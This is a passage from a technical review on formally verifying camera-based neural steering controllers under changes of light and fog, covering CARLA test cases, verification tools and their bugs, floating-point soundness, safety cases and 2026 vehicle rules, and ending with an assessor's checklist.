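A better test is to run the network on both images and compare the steering angles. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds this test into the training of a learned camera model. The method covers one small patch of an image at a time, measures how much the controller's output changes, and gives the most influential pixels the greatest weight. A second penalty applies to the difference between the controller's outputs on the generated and real images. But such a match holds for only one controller. A retrained network may rely on other pixels, and the engineer then has to repeat the comparison.

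The blends need this test too, because only the two images being blended are renders. Fog hides distant things more than near ones. In the Koschmieder model, the share of light that reaches the camera from an object at distance d is e^(−kd), where k is the density of the fog. Suppose the full fog lets through 80% of the light from the road just ahead and 10% from a distant lane marking. Fog of half the density lets through the square root of each share, or 89% and 32%. A blend of strength s between the clear and foggy images lets through 1 − 0.2s and 1 − 0.9s. To match the thinner fog, s would have to be 0.53 for the near road but 0.76 for the distant marking, so no single blend matches it. A half-strength blend with night overlays the daylit road and the headlit one, which doesn't match how the road looks at dusk.

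Ghalan and colleagues report no comparison between the blends and renders of intermediate conditions. An engineer could render fog at several densities and compare the network's steering on those frames with its steering on the nearest blends. If the steering differs, a chain of short blends between neighbouring densities would stay closer to the rendered fog. The chain need not take more computing time, since the verifier already handles each blend in 16 pieces.

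### Sixteen test cases

The study uses two CARLA roads. The highway is a loop that the car drives in both directions. The arterial is a single 2.3 km lap with tighter corners. Another controller steers through its two intersections, and the researchers exclude those stretches from every measurement. Each road has one student network trained on clear frames alone and another trained on all four conditions. Low sun is the strongest disturbance on the arterial, because the sun's angle puts the whole road in the shadow of the terrain and there is no artificial light.

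Each combination of student, road and condition makes one test case, which the car drove for three laps. A case fails if the car leaves its lane by straying more than 0.668 m from the centre. The verifier then bounded the average change in steering along the lap and compared it with the tolerance. In this table, a distance means that the car stayed in its lane and shows how far it strayed from the centre at worst:

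| Student | Condition | Highway, driving | Highway, verdict | Arterial, driving | Arterial, verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained | clear | 0.28 m | certified (trivial) | 0.42 m | certified (trivial) |
| | fog | 0.40 m | certified | left its lane | not certified |
| | night | left its lane | not certified | left its lane | not certified |
| | low sun | left its lane | not certified | left its lane | not certified |
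| Mixed-trained | clear | 0.12 m | certified (trivial) | 0.40 m | certified (trivial) |
| | fog | 0.11 m | certified | 0.59 m | not certified |
| | night | 0.26 m | certified | 0.30 m | not certified |
| | low sun | 0.16 m | certified | 0.67 m | certified |

The four clear cases are trivial because the clear frame is the reference. Computing a bound took about as long as driving the case in the simulator, but the bound covers every strength of the image change, while the drive covers only one.

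### How much the matches prove

The verdict agrees with the driving in ten of the twelve nontrivial cases, and no certified network left its lane. The simple rule that a network can handle the conditions it was trained on and no others is right in eleven. It is wrong only for the clear-trained student in highway fog.

The comparison puts the verifier at a slight disadvantage, though. Ghalan and colleagues verified a mixed-trained student only after it had held its lane in all four conditions, so the outcome of those six cases was settled in advance. The outcomes were not known beforehand for the six cases with clear-trained students, and the verifier was right on all of them, including the highway fog case that the simple rule gets wrong.

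The researchers fitted the reaction horizon to highway laps, so the agreement on the three highway cases partly reflects that fit. The three arterial cases are all failures, so a verifier that certified nothing would have matched them too. The highway fog case is therefore the best evidence, because the verifier certified a network that had never trained on that condition and the car stayed in its lane.

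The one informative certificate on the arterial, for the mixed-trained student in low sun, should be treated with caution because the student strayed 2.19 feet from the centre, which equals the limit to that precision. At night, the same student stayed within 0.30 m (about 1 foot), the best result on that road, yet the verifier did not certify it. This can happen because the bound measures how much the condition changes the average steering, not where the car is in its lane.

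Other networks also had difficulty with fog on the arterial. The team trained sixteen more mixed-condition students, using eight random starting points at each of two widths, and drove 83 laps against a stricter limit. None of the students passed, and all that reached the fog test failed it. Even the large teacher network used 70 to 77% of the available room in fog. After ruling out network size and image resolution, Ghalan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the road, whose tightest curves have a radius of 22 to 27 m, compared with 45 to 63 m on the highway. That is plausible, but the two simulated roads also differ in scenery and shade, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences from those of the curves.

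### Failures at full strength

The title of the study promises to find failures between the test cases. To look for them, the researchers computed the average steering change at different strengths on the arterial. In these figures, 1 is the tolerance, and the sign gives the direction of the steering error:

| Student and condition | Full strength | Worst single strength for the whole lap | Strength free to change along the road |
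|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained, fog | 0.69 | 1.01 at s = 0.41 | not needed |
| Clear-trained, low sun | 0.37 | 1.87 at s = 0.60 | not needed |
| Mixed-trained, fog | within tolerance | within tolerance | 1.179 |
| Mixed-trained, night | within tolerance | within tolerance | −1.210 |

The clear-trained student would have passed a check at full strength alone in both fog and low sun. Yet the car left its lane on every lap in both conditions. Ghalan and colleagues write that the worse values at intermediate strengths explain this, but those values can't explain it by themselves. CARLA applied each condition at full strength along the whole road, so the network never received a frame at s = 0.41 or s = 0.60 on those laps. The car left its lane even though the average error at full strength was small enough to fit within the lane.

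The cause is more likely something the average leaves out. Errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out, or the average may have hidden one bad stretch. This student also had little room for further error even in clear weather. Once it drifted, it saw the road from off-centre positions that the stored frames may not have included. Plotting the steering change where each lap failed would help separate these explanations.

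The highway failure in low sun appears to be of the same kind. The researchers tried letting the strength vary along the road only where no single strength broke the tolerance. On the highway, they needed to do this only for low sun, and it must have been for the clear-trained student, because they certified the other student. If so, in three of the study's five failures the average error was within tolerance at the strength the car drove in. The verdict of "not certified" was right each time, but the reason for it was different from the reason the car left its lane.

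Half-strength fog could still be worse than full fog. Testing this would require a network that drives cleanly at full strength but that the verifier predicts will fail at some single strength in between. The study contains no such network. Ghalan and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and plan to run driving tests under the intermediate conditions later.

### Fog that changes along the road

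The mixed-trained student drove cleanly on the arterial in fog and at night, although the verifier certified neither case. The researchers found actual combinations of strengths, one for each camera position, at which the network's average steering leaves the tolerance. The property is therefore false in both cases, and no sound verifier could have certified it, however tight its bounds.

The property allows changes in fog that no lap in the simulator can contain. The fog may jump from none to full strength, or back, between one position and the next, about 14 m away, while CARLA keeps it the same along the whole road. Real conditions lie between these extremes, since fog comes in patches and a street at night alternates between lamplight and darkness.

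The bounds on the separate pieces could answer a narrower question without another run of the verifier. Let U be the upper limit on the steering change at position p when the strength lies in piece j. In uniform fog, the same piece applies at every position, so the average can't exceed

$$\max_{j}\ \frac{1}{133}\sum_{p=1}^{133} U_{p,j}.$$

The lower limits work the same way. For patchy fog, an engineer could let the piece number change by at most one between neighbouring positions and search for the worst path under this rule. With 16 pieces and 133 positions, the search would take well under a second. The mixed-trained student might pass in uniform fog and fail in patchy fog, and an engineer would learn more from either result than from a single verdict over every possible combination.

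### Images from a learned generator

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, let a neural network learn the set of images. Their method, SEVIN, uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that engineers train together. The encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, and the decoder turns those numbers back into an image. The researchers recorded CARLA's autopilot on a single-lane track, reduced the frames to 80 × 64 grey pixels and compressed each one to eight numbers. The check then has three steps:

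1. Group the frames by steering command, such as all frames with a command between 0.1 and 0.4.
2. Encode each group and draw a region around the resulting points in the eight-dimensional space.
3. Join the decoder to the steering network and use α,β-CROWN to prove that every point in the region leads to a command in the group's own range.

The combined network has 8 inputs instead of 5,120. To include changes of light, the researchers altered the brightness of the frames at random and trained a new autoencoder on the original and altered frames together. They used ranges of 80 to 120%, 60 to 140% and 50 to 150% of the original brightness, which probably means multiplying the pixel values. They tested two steering networks, NvidiaNet and ResNet18:

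| Group of frames | Command required | NvidiaNet, 80–120% | NvidiaNet, 60–140% | ResNet18, 80–120% | ResNet18, 60–140% | ResNet18, 50–150% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| negative commands | at most 0 | proved | proved | proved | proved | proved |
| positive commands | at least 0 | proved | proved | proved | proved | not proved |
| −0.4 to −0.1 | same range | proved | proved | proved | proved | proved |
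| −0.1 to 0.1 | same range | proved | proved | proved | proved | proved |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | same range | not proved | not proved | proved | proved | not proved |

Every proof in the table took less than a second. When the researchers gave each pixel its own interval instead, the two properties about the sign of the command took 3 to 5 seconds, and they held as well. (The paper prints "SAT" for a property that holds, the reverse of what most verifiers mean by it. "UNSAT" there means that the tool couldn't show the property, which may or may not involve a counterexample.)

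Parameshwaran and Wang conclude that ResNet18 is the more robust network. The results support this at the two ranges on which both networks were tested. The evidence that ResNet18 breaks down at 50 to 150% is weaker, because each range has its own autoencoder. The wider set doesn't necessarily contain the narrower one, and the new failures could come partly from the change of autoencoder.

The grouping in the first step is a more serious weakness. The paper's formulas group frames by the controller's output, although other passages refer to the simulator's recorded command. Suppose a controller handles a right-hand bend correctly in normal light but steers left when the frame is half as bright. Grouping by the recorded command keeps the dark frame with the right-hand bends, where steering left violates the property. Grouping by the controller's output moves the frame to the left-hand group,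 where the property requires a left command, so both properties can hold even though the car would leave the road.

The regions also leave out unusual frames, because the researchers keep only points within two standard deviations of the group's centre. That distance would include about 95% of a normal distribution in one dimension, but only about 14% in eight dimensions if the numbers vary independently and equally. The researchers then enlarge the region slightly, which recovers some of the excluded points. Frames with extreme light, which an engineer would most want to check, are among the most likely to be missing.

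The proof covers only images that the decoder can generate. With eight inputs, the decoder can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible 5,120-pixel images, and a real frame almost never matches one of them exactly. Parameshwaran and Wang therefore assume that the controller's output on a frame and on its reconstruction differs by at most a small amount, ideally about 1%. Measuring this difference on recorded frames doesn't limit it for other frames. Even where the assumption holds, a proof that the command is at least 0 for generated images still allows a slightly negative command for real ones. The region also doesn't record how bright each image is, so a proof doesn't establish that the steering for one particular frame is safe at every brightness from 80 to 120%.

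### Driving in a loop with a camera model

A proof about stored frames doesn't cover what the camera sees after a steering error moves the car. Closed-loop verification accounts for this movement. It starts with a range of vehicle positions and uses a camera model to bound the images visible from them. It then bounds the controller's commands for those images, computes the range of positions the vehicle can reach next, and repeats the process. The vehicle is safe if none of the ranges includes an unsafe position.

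In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak obtained a steering result in this way for an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. Their camera model is a generator network that produces an image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers representing variation in the surroundings. They proved that from any start within 10 m of the centre line and 10 degrees of its direction, the aircraft always ends up in a small region near the centre. That region covers 240 of the 16,384 cells into which they divided the possible positions and headings. An earlier method could only narrow it down to 661 cells.

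The same team had more trouble with a car that has to brake behind a stationary vehicle. Their verifier rounds each range outward to whole cells, which measure 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s in this case. A car moving at 0.3 m/s covers 1.5 cm in one control step of 0.05 s, but the rounding allows it to be in the next cell, up to 0.6 m closer to the obstacle. After a hundred steps, even an almost stationary car 60 m away appears able to crash. The verifier couldn't prove any cell safe when it checked one step at a time.

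Cai and colleagues treated three steps as one large network, which reduced rounding and let them prove 2,669 of the 10,000 cells safe. In simulations, the car crashed from another 3,463, and 3,868 remained undecided. When they ran the controller 10 times a second instead of 20, the undecided share fell from 38.7% to 7.4%, but the controller was worse at braking and the car crashed from slightly more cells.

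Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, have since resolved this whole problem with the same kind of generator. They first simulate to find crashes, then split the remaining cells, bound several steps at once and, where that fails, work backwards from the collision. They also designed a camera model that is better suited to changes of light. The extra numbers in the older generator have no physical meaning, so a range of ±0.01 doesn't correspond to a known range of conditions. In the new model, each extra number is a physical quantity such as the lighting, so an engineer can state which light levels a proof covers.

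For a fixed position of the car, the new model starts with a base picture and adds an adjustable amount of another picture for each physical quantity. Later steps rescale and bend the result. This resembles the blend of two renders, except that the model learns the pictures for all positions. Akinwande and colleagues used it on the colour version of the braking problem, which had no earlier verification results. For over 80% of the starting states, they either proved the state safe or found a crash from it. The lighting may change at every control step, so some undecided states might be safe under steady light.

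They point out that their guarantee applies to a real car only as far as the camera model matches the real camera. They trained the model on simulated images and measured its accuracy on held-out frames. A proof about the actual camera would need a bound on the error at every position and light level, which this measurement doesn't provide.

Geng and colleagues drop the extra numbers, so their model gives exactly one image for each position. On a braking problem in CARLA and three simple control tasks, this made the computed safety margins 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with an older kind of generator. But the model can't represent any change of light at a given position.

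In *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues use the exact geometry of a pinhole camera in a computer-drawn scene instead of a learned camera model. For a small region of camera positions, their tool CamVerif computes the range of colours that each pixel can take. These ranges again form a box that includes many impossible images, so the tool divides the region further whenever a collision it finds might be false. It proved that a road-following drone with a 49 × 49 pixel camera would fly 10.5 m through a model of a London street without a collision. The proof took almost three and a half days of computing. Five longer routes in other scenes remained undecided after 20 hours each. The camera always points in the same direction, and nothing in the scenes moves. The scenes' colours are also fixed, so the proofs don't cover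 changes of light.

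## Using the results in a case for deployment

To deploy a steering network, an engineer has to convince an assessor, who may work for the company, an independent body or a regulator. The engineer does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A "safe" verdict from a verifier supports one claim in that argument, and that claim is much narrower than the word "safe" suggests.

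### One claim in full

The low-sun certificate that Ghalan and colleagues computed for their arterial road makes a good example, because they published the networks, frames and code, so an assessor can repeat the calculation. Written out, the claim is roughly this:

> The network in this file, identified by its checksum, has 101,888 ReLUs. The 133 pairs of frames come from one lap of one simulated road, and each pair shows the same view in clear light and in low sun. Blending each clear frame towards its low-sun frame, by any amount chosen separately for each pair, changes the steering by an average of at most 0.84 degrees at the road wheels, compared with the network's own output on the clear frames. This version of CROWN proved this bound with each blend split into 16 pieces.

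Getting from there to "the car steers safely in changing light" takes five more steps, and the proof supports none of them:

1. *Other frames.* The proof doesn't cover the steering commands between the checked frames, or any other road.
2. *Other conditions.* Rain, glare and dust lie outside the set, and a blend of two pictures may not match what a camera records at dusk.
3. *Correct steering on the clean frame.* The proof limits only the change in steering, and this network already strayed 0.40 m in clear light.
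4. *The next image.* The proof uses stored frames, but on the road each command changes what the camera sees next.
5. *The rest of the vehicle.* The network only steered. The proof does not involve speed control, brakes, a worn steering motor or other road users.

In low sun itself, this network only just stayed in its lane, although the certificate was correct.

### What each verdict is worth

A violation is the most useful verdict for an engineer, because it comes with an image on which the network fails the check. The engineer should first run that image through the vehicle's own software to see whether the violation occurs there too. Similarly, Ladner and colleagues, who organise the verification competition, ignore the output a tool reports for its counterexample and rerun the image in one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks.

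If the failure is still there, someone has to judge whether it matters. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, looked through counterexamples that α,β-CROWN had found for image classifiers. For one handwritten-digit network, 79 of 695 were not real errors, since a person might read the altered image the same way the network did. One of their examples is a 0 that had come to look like a 6. For a network that classifies colour photographs, the figure was 35 of 615. (The paper gives 12.86% for the digits, but its own counts come to 11.4%.)

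A steering network doesn't assign labels, so reviewers should judge a failure by whether the camera could record such a frame and whether a careful driver would steer differently on it. If they dismiss the image, they should still record it and their reason, because otherwise a company could dismiss any inconvenient failure as unrealistic.

Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, guidance hosted by the University of York, suggest fixing a realistic failure by generating more images like the counterexample and retraining on them. Retraining changes the weights, so the earlier proofs no longer apply, and the engineer has to check every frame again, including those that had passed.

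A timeout doesn't show whether the network is safe, so a safety case needs to report it as a timeout rather than omit it or replace it with a guess. The competition's scoring can reward guessing, which may be acceptable there. It gives 10 points for a correct verdict, none for a timeout and −150 for a wrong one, so a tool gains on average by guessing "safe" whenever the guess is more than 93.75% likely to be right.

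The percentage proved safe also depends on which images are counted. In the Airbus study, Elboher and colleagues proved that 87% of the images whose checks finished were safe under the strongest brightness shift. The proven images are only 71% of all the test images, which include those that exceeded the time limit and those the classifier got wrong even without the shift. An assessor who hears only "87%" will probably take it as a share of all images.

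A pass rate's value as evidence depends on how the frames were sampled. Suppose 300 frames from 20 drives all pass. If the frames were independent, this result would support a true pass rate of at least 99% at 95% confidence. But frames from the same drive share a road, weather and time of day. If they nearly always pass or fail together, the sample is worth about 20 independent frames, and the true rate could be as low as 86% at the same confidence, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05.

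### The verified network and the one in the car

Most verifiers prove properties of the network under exact arithmetic, but the car's computer rounds its results. A ReLU adds no rounding error, but addition can, and the result can depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it subtracts 2²⁴ before adding 1. The order can change with the chip, the software library and the number of images processed at once.

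In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that a verifier can correctly bound the outputs of a network computed in exact arithmetic and still miss an output of the deployed network. They also built networks that recognised digits well in some computing environments but almost never in others. Each verifier they tested missed the planted fault in at least one of these networks.

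Those networks were deliberate sabotage. In an ordinary network the effect is far smaller, and an engineer can bound it with a standard result about rounding. If each operation has a relative error of at most u, a sum of n products is off by at most about nu times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order. Dave's units add 75, 600, 576 and 100 products in its four layers, plus one constant each. The error in the steering angle is therefore at most about

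$$(76+601+577+101)\times 2^{-24}\,A\approx 0.00008\,A .$$

Here A is the output the network would give if every weight, constant and pixel value were replaced by its absolute value. If A is 100 times the tolerance, rounding can shift each output by up to 0.8% of the tolerance. The property compares two outputs, so the combined shift can reach 1.6%, and proving the property with a tolerance 2% tighter would cover it. A network built to exploit rounding would have an enormous A, so computing A would expose it.

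If the chip also does its sums in 16-bit arithmetic, the factor in this margin rises from 0.00008 to about 0.66, which makes the margin useless. The formula also doesn't cover the faster convolution methods that some libraries use in place of plain sums. Szász and colleagues see two ways to get a sound check. The verifier can follow the exact order and rounding of a fully predictable computer, or the network can run in fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known limit.

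Another option is to verify the program code itself. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, ran eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%, so about a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time, so they are not yet usable for a steering network.

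The same study shows that a property that holds in exact arithmetic can fail when a computer rounds its results. The function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use instead of a ReLU, never decreases in exact arithmetic as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, it equals 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. A drop that small would hardly matter to a car, but a proof that relies on the function never decreasing would be wrong about the program. Manino and colleagues add that ONNX, the usual file format for verification, leaves out many of the details that determine such results.

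Quantisation, like retraining, produces a different network that needs its own proof. A late retraining is easy to overlook because the new network usually has the same name, size and average accuracy as the old one. The check takes only minutes for a small network, so there is little reason not to repeat it.

### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers are large programs and contain bugs. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported every property of a group of vision transformers as proved, but the results later turned out to be unsound. No other tool had found a counterexample, so the error did not show up in the scores.

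Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test verification tools on problems with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to fail on chosen images while resisting the attacks that normally find such failures. This left 206 problems with hidden counterexamples, so a tool that returns "safe" for any of them has a bug.

The 2023 version of Marabou returned "safe" for 29 of them. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, two of the strongest verifiers, each returned "safe" for ten when they split ReLUs. Both tools used the auto_LiRPA library, which treated every average-pooling layer (one that replaces each small block of values with its average) as having a stride equal to the width of the block. When the stride differed, the library computed wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

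Two verifiers that agree may therefore share a mistake, so a second check is more useful if it uses a tool that shares no code with the first. None of the tools gave a false proof on networks made only of convolutional or fully connected layers with ReLUs, and the Dave steering network is built this way. But the test images were only 5 × 5 pixels, so the tests could have missed bugs that appear at larger sizes.

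Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN in the 2026 competition. These counts include violations that a tool reported without a valid counterexample, so the number of false proofs is lower. Some tools don't claim to give proofs. Kaulen and colleagues quote SobolBox's developer, who describes the tool's "unsat" verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", but a results file lists them in the same way as other tools' verdicts.

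A better remedy would be for the verifier to write out its proof, including every case it split the problem into and the arithmetic that bounds each one. A much smaller program could then check the proof, and the assessor would have to trust only that program. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal for the competition. Such checkers exist, but according to Zhou and colleagues each works only with its own verifier.

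Until then, an assessor can try the verifier on problems with known answers, such as the competition's 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas, half of which have a solution. The assessor can also run ordinary test images from each set through the steering network, since an angle outside the computed range can expose a bug in the verifier or a wrong formula.

### Standards for road vehicles and aircraft

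The main road-vehicle standards cover different parts of the problem. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a failed sensor or a software error. Hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned fall under ISO 21448, such as when low sun makes the network steer the car out of its lane even though the camera and software work as designed. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the safety argument to AI components, and UL 4600 covers the autonomous product as a whole.

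A proof about the steering network would fit most naturally under ISO 21448, as evidence about one identified cause of unsafe behaviour, while ISO/PAS 8800 would cover the network itself. A safety case under UL 4600 would have to supply the rest of the argument, from the network to the car. Ghalan and colleagues point out that all these standards assume developers can list the ways a component may fail, which is hard for a network that goes straight from pixels to steering. A proof can rule out one of those failures for the frames checked, but it doesn't supply the list.

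The paper presents its results as possible evidence for a safety case and cites no standard that demands such a proof. It also warns that it uses "certified" to mean only that a bound stayed below a limit, not that anyone has approved the car.

Aviation has gone further. Elboher and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects verification of neural networks to become an accepted way to meet its requirements (a "means of compliance"). EASA adds that current methods are limited in the size of network and the kinds of property they can handle, and in its AI Roadmap it calls for more general guarantees of a network's stability. In 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace published a report on formal methods for learning assurance.

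Collins also proposed the competition problems on estimating a component's remaining life. These cover robustness and properties with a more direct meaning, such as a limit on the estimate whenever certain sensor readings lie in given ranges. Such properties are harder to write for a camera image, because nobody has a formula for "the road bends left" in terms of pixels.

### The rules on automated driving in late 2026

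On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) says they are built around a safety case and a safety management system. Manufacturers have to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a news agency report, lists simulation, track tests and road trials as ways to show this, along with audits, credible test tools and monitoring after the car is on sale.

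Neither account mentions formal proofs about neural networks, as a requirement or as an accepted method. The rules probably allow them, because the vehicle-safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir calls the approach technology neutral in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), and a manufacturer can generally include any relevant evidence in a safety case. Nothing suggests that an authority would accept a proof in place of driving tests.

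The legal effect differs by country. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum voted twice, under two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement, including those of the EU, will accept vehicles approved by one another. The United States, China and Canada voted under a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing from before the vote, says that each country must implement the 1998 version through its own regulatory process. The June adoption therefore didn't by itself change what a manufacturer must show in the United States.

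An official of the working party that developed the rules expects them to enter into force in January 2027, although WAM reported that they would do so in about a month. The two timings may refer to different agreements. The rules exclude driver-assistance systems, so they would not apply to a small steering network that only helps a human driver stay in the lane.

### How much weight a proof deserves

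Formal proofs can support a case for deployment where driving tests fall short. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate that, on a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million km, it would take about 6.62 billion km of test driving to show that an automated car does better at the usual 5% significance level. A change to the software could mean starting again. A proven bound also covers levels of fog or darkness that no test drive has sampled.

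Grese and Pasareanu, who favour verification, acknowledge that these guarantees cover only small regions around individual inputs, and a reviewer of the 2018 check also criticised this. Grese and Pasareanu suggest checking inputs against larger verified regions while a system is running, to identify those it can trust. This would rarely help with a camera, because a new frame would have to match a stored one within the noise limit at all 30,000 of Dave's input values, and a car's camera almost never captures the same frame twice.

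Even a perfect proof can add little to a weak argument. Suppose an assessor allows a 5% chance of error in the verified claim and in each of the five steps after it. The chance that at least one of them is wrong could be as high as 30%, and a perfect proof of the claim would lower that maximum only to 25%.

The 6.62 billion km figure is a good argument that driving tests alone are not enough, but it doesn't show that proofs about brightness, contrast and pixel noise fill the gap. Most of what could cause a fatal accident, such as a pedestrian or a stopped lorry, is outside every set of images checked in these studies.

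The critics are right about road safety as a whole, and a steering proof should not replace any test driving. But the proof should carry weight where the safety case claims that a change of light will not move the steering by more than a stated amount. If the allowed changes include noise or several changes at once, no practical number of test images could establish that claim. The check is also useful before any driving, because engineers can retrain a network that fails on a realistic image without putting anyone in a car.

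### Checklist for a submitted result

1. Compute the checksum of the network file in the vehicle and compare it with the one in the claim. If they differ, the proof doesn't apply.
2. Ask who chose the frames, from how many drives, and whether anyone removed frames afterwards.
3. Look at the images at both ends of each set, after they have passed through the vehicle's own image software.
4. Convert the tolerance to an angle at the road wheels, then work out how soon a steady error of that size would take the car out of its lane at its top permitted speed.
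5. Add the network's error on the clean frames to the tolerance. The sum is the largest steering error that the proof allows.
6. Count the safe, violated and undecided cases and check that they add up to the number of frames chosen. The published totals for Dave did not.
7. Replay every counterexample on the vehicle's computer, and read the reason given for each one that the engineer dismissed as unrealistic.
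8. Find out which version and mode of the verifier produced each "safe" verdict, and whether it rests on a proof or on samples. Try that version on problems with known answers.
9. Repeat some of the proofs, on frames of your own choosing, with a verifier that shares no code with the original one.
10. Ask which number format the vehicle uses and how much of the tolerance the engineer set aside for rounding.
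11. For each of the five steps from the proof to the road, ask what other evidence supports it. Where there is none, cut the conclusion back to what the proof covers.
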